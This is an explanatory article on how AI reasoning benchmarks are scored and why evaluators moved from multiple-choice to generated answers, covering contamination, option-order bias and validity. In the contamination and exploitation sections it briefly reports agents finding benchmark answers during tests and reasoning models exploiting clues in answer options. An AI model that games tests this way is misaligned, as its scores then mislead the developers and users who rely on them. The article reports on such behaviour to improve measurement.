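# From multiple-choice tests to generated answers: how AI reasoning benchmarks changed and what became harder to measure

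## How language models are tested

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and governments use them to choose between models or to judge what a new one can do. Reasoning benchmarks have questions that take several steps to answer, such as an arithmetic word problem or a program with a bug that the model must find and then fix.

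Language model testing has moved from picking among options to producing text, programs and sequences of actions. Among the best-known benchmarks, MMLU, from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which require a lot of knowledge. GSM8K, from 2021, consists of grade-school math word problems for which the model writes out a solution. In SWE-bench Verified, a later benchmark, the model gets a real bug report from a Python project and has to change the project's code until its tests pass.

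Software marks nearly all answers, because having people read every one would be too slow and expensive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know.

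### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write this as P(xₙ | x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where xₙ is the candidate next token and x₀ to xₙ₋₁ are the tokens before it. Evaluators can use these probabilities in two different ways.

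Testers can have a language model either rate an existing text or write a new one. To rate a text, the model processes it in a single pass, which gives the probability of each token in it. Combining these gives the probability of the whole text. To write a text, software picks one token from the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Writing takes much more computation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that rating a fixed answer takes one pass, while writing an answer takes one pass per token.

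Software usually chooses the next token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of the top token rises to about 0.92, and at 2 it falls to about 0.48, which makes the other three more likely to be drawn. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature zero" means that the software always takes the most probable token, which is also called greedy decoding. This should give the same answer every time, but NAAIMES notes that outputs still vary, for instance because of the way a provider batches requests.

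### One question in three forms

A test question might be how many pencils a shop with 17 boxes of 24 pencils and 9 loose pencils has. The answer is 17 × 24 + 9 = 417.

As a multiple-choice item, the pencil question might have the options (A) 50, (B) 408, (C) 417 and (D) 561. Each wrong option results from a likely mistake: adding the three numbers, forgetting the loose pencils, or putting nine extra pencils in every box. The model receives the question, the four options and the word "Answer:". It then assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the evaluator's software compares only those for A, B, C and D. If C has the highest of the four, the answer is marked correct. The model has written nothing, so there is no working to inspect.

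Some evaluators vary this procedure by leaving out the lettered list and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer as a continuation of the question, which requires a correction for answer length. Others have the model generate a letter and check whether it is correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing probabilities is more common for models that have only been through pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, because these models often don't answer questions in a set format. Checking a generated answer is standard for models that have had further training.

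In the second form, the model receives the question without options, usually with an instruction to finish with a single number. It writes a response such as "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 + 9 = 417, so the shop has 417 pencils." Software extracts the final number and compares it with the reference answer, which the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. Only the final number counts, so a model gets full marks for nonsense that ends in 417 and none for sound reasoning if it miscopies the last digit. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a correct final answer is too little evidence of how the model reached it, and they want evaluators to judge the steps as well. Developers' announcements still mostly report the share of correct answers.

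The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, affect whether it gets the answer right. A single pass through the model uses a fixed number of computational layers, however hard the question is, which limits how many steps that depend on earlier ones it can carry out. Writing gets round this limit because once the model has written "408", that number becomes part of the input to the next pass and the model can build on it. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under idealised assumptions, a transformer (the standard design for language models) allowed to write t tokens before answering can simulate any t-step computation on a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer.

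A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many such models have a setting that controls how much reasoning they do. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report that setting with the score, because more reasoning generally improves results but costs more, a trade-off that is especially marked in areas such as advanced mathematics. Two scores for the same model may well reflect quite different test conditions.

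In the third form, the model may also run code. Its input contains the question and a description of the tool, such as a Python interpreter. For example, the model might first output a request to run `17*24+9`. Other software runs the code and adds the result, 417, to the model's input, and the model writes its final answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as a cycle of reasoning, action and observation that repeats until the model answers.

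The mark for the pencil question still depends on the final number. Many tasks of this type have no final number, so evaluators check the state of the model's environment after it finishes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of booking a flight. The model may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the mark depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

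In the third form, Python does the multiplication, so a correct answer of 417 is evidence that the model can turn a story into an expression and use a tool, but hardly any evidence that the model can multiply. The ability being tested has changed, even though the question and reference answer are the same in all three forms.

### Agents, scaffolds and harnesses

An agent is a model that acts in steps through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model alone only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, instructions and memory and carries out the actions the model requests. In an official notice, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. The harness is the separate software that administers the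 benchmark. It presents the tasks, runs the model or agent, and computes the score.

The terms "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled meanings, even among specialists. Anthropic treats "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold and calls the software that administers the test an "evaluation harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the two terms, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and executes its requests. One of its contributors had left a machine-learning conference that spring wondering why no two explanations of the words agreed.

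A test of an agent measures the model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic points out, so a better score may come from an improvement in either.

### Validity and reproducibility

A score can lack validity or reproducibility, and the two problems are largely unrelated. A score is valid to the extent that it measures the ability it is said to measure, and reproducible to the extent that repeating the evaluation gives the same score.

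For a score that repeats exactly and measures the wrong thing, consider an experiment by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They took MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, and trained a small language model to pick the correct option from the options alone. It never saw a question. On items held back from its training it scored 41%, where guessing would give 10%. Nothing in this procedure need involve chance once the training is over, so an evaluator could rerun the test all week and get 41% each time. But the number cannot measure the ability to answer questions, since there were no questions. (It doesn't follow that ordinary models exploit the same patterns when they do see the question. The experiment establishes that the patterns are there to exploit.)

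The flight-booking test has the opposite problem. It checks the database for a reservation, which measures the intended ability about as directly as possible, but Anthropic reports that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose an agent has an even chance of completing each of ten bookings. Its score on a single run will fall between 3 and 7 about nine times in ten, so a developer who ran the test twice could easily see an apparent improvement without having changed the agent. Averaging repeated runs removes much of this variation, but it does not fix the problem revealed by the classifier that never saw the questions.

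Subtler failures of validity are more common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME questions use numbers that work out neatly by hand, so a high score on them does not predict how well a model will handle less convenient numbers. The pencil question has the same weakness.

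Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, published between 2018 and 2024. About 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards institute NIST, still described consistent practices for validity and reproducibility as only beginning to emerge.

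### Seen questions and practised tasks

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains benchmark questions, answers or near copies of them. If the training data included the pencil question, the model may return the memorized answer, 417, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions.

Run-time leakage occurs when a model gains access to a benchmark's answers during the test, typically because an agent finds them while searching the web. Researchers at Scale AI named the web version "search-time contamination" in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, use "solution contamination" for any case in which a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution.

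Neither definition covers practice on similar problems. A developer can train a model on hundreds of thousands of school word problems, none of them from GSM8K, and the model's GSM8K score will probably rise. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it can distort comparisons between models. Their evidence is now dated, since it covers 56 models from 2024 and earlier. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on the relevant kind of task, both gaps shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

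A further check by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues makes it unlikely that the newer models' advantage comes mainly from memorising test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the evaluators rated each answer as a continuation of the question, but they did when the same questions came with a lettered list of options. Memorising the questions should help in both formats, whereas practice with lettered lists helps only when there is a list.

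Nwadike and colleagues are more critical of practice. They count exposure to a benchmark's own training examples as "task contamination", a milder problem than having seen the test items. They argue that a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand can treat the next as a familiar pattern. Much of this disagreement is about what the score is for. People who want a model to solve school word problems have no reason to mind that it practised them, but people who treat GSM8K as evidence of general reasoning do.

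The two kinds of exposure are also hard to tell apart. Developers commonly search training data for runs of text that match the benchmark, but *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) notes that a shared run of 13 tokens may come from a stock instruction or a repeated template, so it does not by itself establish a leak. The search can also miss real copies. The pencil problem retold with bread rolls on baking trays, for example, might share no long run of words with the original. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded items like this. Scores rose even on questions from the same benchmark that the models had not seen in any wording, though not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded copies could raise those scores about as much as exact copies did, or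 more.

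## How multiple-choice scoring works and where it fails

Even on questions no model has seen before, a multiple-choice score depends on how the evaluator turns the model's probabilities into a choice. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different answers to the same question.

### From probabilities to a choice

To rate an option as a continuation of the question, software multiplies the probabilities of the option's tokens. In practice it adds logarithms, since a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. For an option made of tokens t₁ to tₘ, the score is

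log P(t₁ | question) + log P(t₂ | question, t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | question, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Each extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so some evaluators divide the total by m, the number of tokens.

Suppose a question asks why ice floats on water, and two of the options are "It is cold" and "It is less dense than liquid water". Treat each word as one token, with invented probabilities. Both options start with "It" (0.5) and "is" (0.4). In the short option, "cold" has a probability of 0.05, so the whole option has a probability of 0.01 and a natural logarithm of −4.61. In the long option, the remaining five words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.8, so the whole option has a probability of 0.0032 and a logarithm of −5.74. "It is cold" therefore scores higher, even though it is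 wrong. Dividing each logarithm by the number of tokens changes the scores to −1.54 and −0.82, so the correct option scores higher.

Dividing an option's score by its length doesn't always help, because easy tokens raise the average whether or not the option is true. For example, "than" and "water" are easy to predict after "less dense". A long wrong answer full of stock phrases would also get a higher average.

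Evaluators can avoid the problem of length by comparing only the probabilities of the letters, as for the pencil question, but the model then has to connect the right answer to its letter. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) mentions failure at this step as one proposed explanation for why scores change when evaluators rename or reorder the options. It also cites evidence that probability scoring is more sensitive to prompt wording than scoring generated answers is.

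### One benchmark, three scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three programs used to score the same questions. The program from MMLU's creators compared the probabilities of the four letters. Stanford's HELM had the model generate a letter. The leaderboard used a program from the non-profit EleutherAI, which added up the log-probabilities over each letter and the full text of its option.

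| Model | Letters compared | Letter generated | Full options compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B beat both LLaMA models under the third program and lost to both under the other two. GPT-NeoX-20B was barely better than guessing when it had to use letters, but clearly better when the software rated full answers, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into another. (The three prompts also differed slightly in wording, which may account for some of the gap.)

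Even the two letter methods can disagree on a question. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the model's most probable next token was "Zygote", but the correct letter was the most probable of the four answer letters. A program that compares only those letters would mark the answer correct, while one that checks the generated text would mark it wrong.

EleutherAI soon changed its program to match the original method, and Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models. Reported scores continued to differ after the change. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cited a Gemini model that scored 71.8% according to Google and 65.22% according to outside researchers, though both used five example questions in the prompt. Many developers had not published enough of their prompts for anyone to repeat the test.

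### The order of the options

Early studies found that reordering the options could change a model's answer, which means the model was not relying only on their content. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in which reordering produced accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark. *When Benchmarks are Targets*, by Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, found that it also changed model rankings on MMLU and similar tests.

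In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) studied how the order of the options affects the answers of 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at each letter. When asked what type of energy a radiator gives off (heat, light, solar or electrical), Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, picks A in all four rotations, so it is right only when "heat" is at A. In the other three rotations, "heat" still gets 32% to 44% of the probability, but the option at A gets more.

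Ok and colleagues call this a flip, because the chosen option changes with the order. A question without a flip lands once on each letter as the options rotate, so only flips can make the overall letter counts uneven. This gives an exact identity,

std(f) = F × std(g)

where F is the share of questions that flip, f is each letter's share of all answers, g is its share of the answers to flipping questions, and std is the standard deviation across letters. Two quite different models can therefore look the same on a summary measure of bias. If 40% of questions flip and 40% of those answers fall on A, the model picks A 31% of the time overall. If only 10% flip but 85% of those answers fall on A, the total is again 31%.

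Reducing a model's preference for certain letters does not necessarily reduce flips. On benchmarks with at least three options, moving every correct answer to the same letter produced an average accuracy gap of 16.7 percentage points between the best and worst letters. One remedy estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that out. It cut the gap to 9.6 points but barely changed the number of flips. Another asks each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. It cut the gap to 8.2 points, reduced flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But flips fell partly because the models settled on wrong answers, and the share of questions on which they chose the same wrong option in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

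Larger models and models that reason before answering are generally less affected by the position of the correct answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) placed the correct MMLU answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D. With five example questions in the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, varied by 56.9 points. It varied by about 5 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2 varied by between 2.2 and 8.1 points depending on the prompt. Size helps less consistently than the paper suggests, since Qwen3-235B varied by 12.1 points under the plainest prompt and Qwen3-8B by only 6.6. GPT-5.2 was also more affected on a Chinese version of the test, where its accuracy varied by 20.8 points even with reasoning.

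For the newest models, much of what looks like an order effect may be ordinary randomness. Ok and colleagues also tested three closed models on 535 MMLU questions. Reordering the options changed 1.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and asking the identical question again changed 1.7%. Reordering clearly had an additional effect only for GPT-6 Luna, where it changed 21.0% of answers, compared with 16.8% for repeating the question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed whether the answer was right on 0.5% to 6.2% of items for leading models and 25% to 30% for small models. Answers changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right.

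Some of this stability follows from high accuracy alone. If a question flips, the model must have answered it wrong in at least one of its k rotations, so the share of questions that flip cannot exceed k(1 − A), where A is accuracy averaged over the rotations. A model with 98% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 8% of them. A strong model will therefore look insensitive to option order on an easy benchmark, even if it isn't.

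### Answering without the question

Reordering the options does not remove clues in the options themselves. Chandak and colleagues trained several classifiers from Qwen3-4B, a small model, including the one that scored 41% on MMLU-Pro without seeing any questions. They used a benchmark's training set where one existed, and otherwise trained on half of the test and scored on the other half.

| Benchmark | Chance | Classifier that saw only the options |
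|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Two of these benchmarks were made to fix flaws in earlier ones. TruthfulQA v2 was created after it was discovered that the original's questions could often be answered by picking the odd one out among the options. GoldenSwag is a subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag, made up of items that models found harder to answer without the question. Yet the classifier did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, where it scored 87%. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to add wrong options to MMLU questions, which may have left the original answers recognisable by their style.

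As with MMLU-Pro, these results show that correct options can be told from wrong ones without the question, but they don't show that ordinary models do this during a test. The classifier was trained on labelled options from the same benchmark. Without that training, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options alone, and a model given the question may not need the clues. A better classifier might find patterns that this one missed, so the figures are a lower limit on how separable the options are.

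A stronger model may be able to pick correct answers from the options alone without practice. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% right with the questions hidden. Ovcharov then showed it each set of options in eight random orders and removed the questions it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same set, also from the options alone.

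Ovcharov also had to rule out letter preferences. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered set, which looks like a small leak, but it picked A on 92% of items, and A was correct more often than other letters. Ovcharov therefore put the correct option at each of the four letters in turn. A model that ignores the options' content averages exactly 25% on this test, however strongly it prefers a letter, so any score above that comes from the options' text. By this measure, GPT-5.6 gained 26.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.0, while 14 of the 18 models gained 3.1 or less.

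Whether picking an answer without seeing the question is cheating depends on the item. One item is about what a child under 14 may legally do alone, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". The first is the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code, so someone who picks it without seeing the question knows some law, though not necessarily how to apply it.

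Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read models' chains of thought to find out what they do when they see only the answer options. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was included, but in only 15 when it was missing. GPT-5 still reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, from the options alone.

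Some of the chains of thought relied on shallow clues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the model recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and chose correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw. They acknowledge two weaknesses in their evidence. A written chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its choice, and a model that had seen the benchmark in training would also be good at guessing its questions.

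### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

A more direct way to measure what the options contribute is to give a model the same questions with and without them. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks, converting multiple-choice questions to free answers and the reverse. They define exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

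where A_MC is accuracy when the model sees k options before it reasons, and A_FT is accuracy when it sees none and writes a free answer. With four options, A_MC = 0.9 and A_FT = 0.6, this gives 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20.

Rearranged, the formula gives E as the actual score minus the score expected with random guessing. A model that solves 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70. The actual score is 0.90, so E is 0.20, meaning the options add 20 correct answers per 100 questions beyond what random guessing would explain.

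Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without. OpenAI's o3 had less room to gain, because it already answered 77% of questions correctly without options. Reasoning models generally had higher E than other models. A reasoning model that was right with options and wrong without had sometimes worked out nearly the right number and then picked the closest option, but this innocent explanation accounted for only about 23% of such cases.

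E still includes things few people would call exploitation, such as a student beating random guessing by using real knowledge to rule out two options. E also depends on how free answers are graded. Raman and colleagues graded them with fixed rules, and any correct answer the rules rejected would lower A_FT and raise E.

The timing of the reasoning made a large difference. In another version of the test, where the model reasoned about the question before seeing the options and then gave a single letter, multiple choice remained a good proxy for free answers. This procedure is hard to apply to most reasoning models because they reason again once the options appear. Raman and colleagues could enforce it on Qwen3 models, which let users turn off reasoning for the second step.

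Researchers have also replaced one option with a statement that none of the others was correct. This statement was the right answer for a quarter of four-option questions. When reasoning models could reconsider after seeing such a list, most scores fell by 2 to 15 points, which suggests that the presence of the correct answer had been helping them. However, when these models saw only the options, without the question, they chose "none" 56% of the time, and their chains of thought often treated the item as a trick question.

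Using more and harder wrong options, as MMLU-Pro does, did not stop models from gaining from the options alone. Nearly every model gained less this way on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but reasoning models still gained more on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU.

### Repairing the format or dropping it

Teachers have dealt with guessing and badly written options for a century, and Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber want benchmark creators to borrow their methods. One is negative marking, in which a wrong answer on a question with k options loses 1/(k − 1) of a point and a blank scores zero. A random guess among four options then averages 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 points. This deals only with blind guessing, so the classifier that got 41% on MMLU-Pro would still earn 0.41 − 0.59/9, or about 0.34 points per question.

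Contrast sets, another of their proposals, target that problem by pairing two questions that have the same options but different answers. With the options "the sun" and "rain", one question is what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other is which increases moisture. A model that ignores the question and picks the same option both times gets exactly one of the pair right.

They also recommend item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is negative, weaker models do better on the question than stronger ones, which often points to an error in the answer key.

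Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned some of these ideas into a tool and audited 12 benchmarks. The tool uses language models to check whether each item is online, has a shortcut in its options, or breaks any of 19 rules for writing test questions. An item counts as having a shortcut only if models choose correctly without the question and also fail to guess what the question was. On TruthfulQA, models answered 83% of items correctly from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. The 6% figure may be too low, because the audit also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that remembers an item will easily guess its question, which stops the item from counting.

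Poorly written questions affected model rankings more than questions with shortcuts did. Models scored lower on questions that broke two or more writing rules, so flawed questions can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. Removing those questions changed the ranking of ten models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random. Removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the ranking.

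Repairs often introduce new faults. The auditors judged that 22% of MMLU-Pro items had a correct option marked as wrong, up from 10% in MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but one of the added wrong options is "does not change". When the auditors had GPT-5.2 rewrite faulty TruthfulQA items, the share breaking two or more rules fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new error. When Ovcharov rewrote the wrong options on the judges' examination, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%. This also leaks information about the answer, because options that models find implausible are then more likely to be correct.

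Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the options and have a second model compare the free answer with the reference answer, which they find agrees much better with human graders. Free answers are also closer to ordinary use. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate that only about 7% of queries in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to judge or compare given answers, while multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. They still want to keep multiple choice because they consider open-ended alternatives, such as having people or models rate responses, harder to reproduce, easier to game and difficult to extend to every subject. Multiple choice also suits tasks that consist of choosing, such as ranking several candidate answers.

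The case for dropping the options is stronger when an answer makes sense without them. Dropping them removes letter preferences, order effects and clues in the options, whereas repaired options need checking again whenever a better model appears, as GPT-5.6's score on the filtered judges' examination illustrates. But many existing questions would need rewriting before they could be used without options. Raman and colleagues removed MMLU-Pro questions that were unfinished sentences or that referred to their options with phrases like "which of the following". That left 7,130 of 12,032 questions, some of which still had answers that the study's rules could not grade. For future tests, they recommend questions that can be answered without the options, with separate scores for solving the problem and for choosing from the list.

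## Why evaluators moved to generated answers

Evaluators first stopped comparing the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options and had models write their answers instead. Later, they also stopped supplying options, though this change was less complete.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, combines the old and new methods. According to *SOD* (2026), which tests small agents on it, domain experts with PhDs in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. Evaluators mostly use its strictest subset, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes these as questions that both expert validators got right and most non-experts missed. The model receives a question with four options, writes out reasoning of any length and ends with a line such as "Answer: C". Software marks only the letter. A random guess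 therefore still succeeds a quarter of the time, and the model can still use clues in the options.

### What developers and rankings report

Most of the benchmarks in some developers' 2024 model announcements were still multiple choice. Raman and colleagues report that 66% of the tasks in Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1 were multiple choice, as were three of the four datasets in OpenAI's post on o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

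Developers have kept reporting the old tests while adding new ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026, and eight of them, including GPT-5.4 in March 2026, included a score on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. The list covers only the 56 benchmarks in that study, so it can't show what share of the tests in each announcement were multiple choice. Comparing announcements is also difficult because developers choose different tests. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) summarises a survey of 139 model releases from 2025, in which 63.2% of the highlighted benchmarks appeared in only one developer's releases.

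Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. The change is easier to follow in this index because the history of its contents is public. The main changes since August 2025, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, were as follows.

| Version | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (August 2025) | AIME 2025 (mathematics), IFBench (following instructions) | AIME 2024, MATH-500 |
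| 3.0 (September 2025) | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | none |
| 4.0 (January 2026) | GDPval-AA (professional work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (physics) | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | newer versions of three agentic tests | IFBench |
| 4.2 (September 2026) | AA-Briefcase (office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) | GPQA Diamond |
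| 5.0 (October 2026) | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source projects), Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | Humanity's Last Exam, GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR |

Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its index in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September. In October it removed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions that includes some multiple choice. It lists none of the nine tests in November's version 5.0.1 as multiple choice. It still runs two multiple-choice tests outside the index, one with questions about images and one in several languages.

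### Saturated tests and models that reason

Much of the pressure to replace MMLU and its successors came from saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. The top three MMLU-Pro scores measured by Artificial Analysis are 89.8%, 89.5% and 89.5%, and the first two belong to the same model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at different reasoning settings. Not all of the remaining 10% is room for improvement, because many MMLU-Pro items have a second correct option that the answer key marks as wrong.

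Evaluators first responded to saturation by writing harder multiple-choice questions, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA are the best-known results. They could have continued doing so, so saturation alone does not explain why they dropped the answer options. Chandak and colleagues argue that harder multiple-choice questions were the wrong fix because choosing an answer and producing one are different tasks. A model answering freely has to produce any one of the correct answers, whereas a model answering a multiple-choice question only has to tell one correct answer from a few wrong ones, which it may manage without being able to produce a correct answer itself. Removing the options therefore makes the same questions harder, and Chandak and colleagues found that benchmarks close to saturation as multiple choice had more room for improvement when models answered freely.

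Reasoning models gave evaluators another reason to let models write before answering. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI finds that after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the top score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. This was not a controlled experiment, and the newer models may have improved for other reasons too. An evaluator who compares the probabilities of the answer letters straight after the question gives a model no chance to reason, and so misses any improvement that reasoning brings. Most reasoning models can't be tested that way, since they always write a chain of thought first.

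That explains why models write out their answers, but not why evaluators removed the answer options. A reasoning model can write ten pages and then choose a letter such as "C", as it does on GPQA.

Limited access to commercial models may also have contributed to the change. Anyone can compute the probabilities an open model assigns to the answer options, but if a service returns only text, outsiders can score only that text. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, follows the usual practice. It uses option probabilities to score base models, which have only been through pretraining, and written answers to score the rest, which include nearly all commercial models. It explains this choice by saying that models with further training can follow instructions, so restricted access is at most part of the explanation.

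### Checkable answers and useful work

Developers train reasoning models largely by trial and error on problems whose answers software can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code on test cases. Developers can then use the same software almost unchanged to evaluate the model, provided the test problems are new.

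Researchers' choice of tests fits this account but doesn't prove it. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* uses seven benchmarks, of which three have mathematical answers, two require Python programs and two are multiple choice. A high score may partly reflect practice on problems of the same type, an effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured on GSM8K.

Mathematics and programming contests still differ from most people's work. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of its index in June, it described the update as a shift toward agentic workloads. It gave 6% of the weight to GPQA and 20%, the largest share, to GDPval-AA, which has models produce the documents and other files that a professional would. Artificial Analysis (2026) said the new tests in version 4.2, released in September, were closer to real use. It doubled the weight of privately held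 test material to 40% to make the index harder to game.

### What the new tests consist of

Software marks only the final answer in the mathematics tests, as it does in the written form of the pencil question. GSM8K and MATH (a set of 12,500 competition problems) established this format in 2021. Both are now of little use for comparing the best models.

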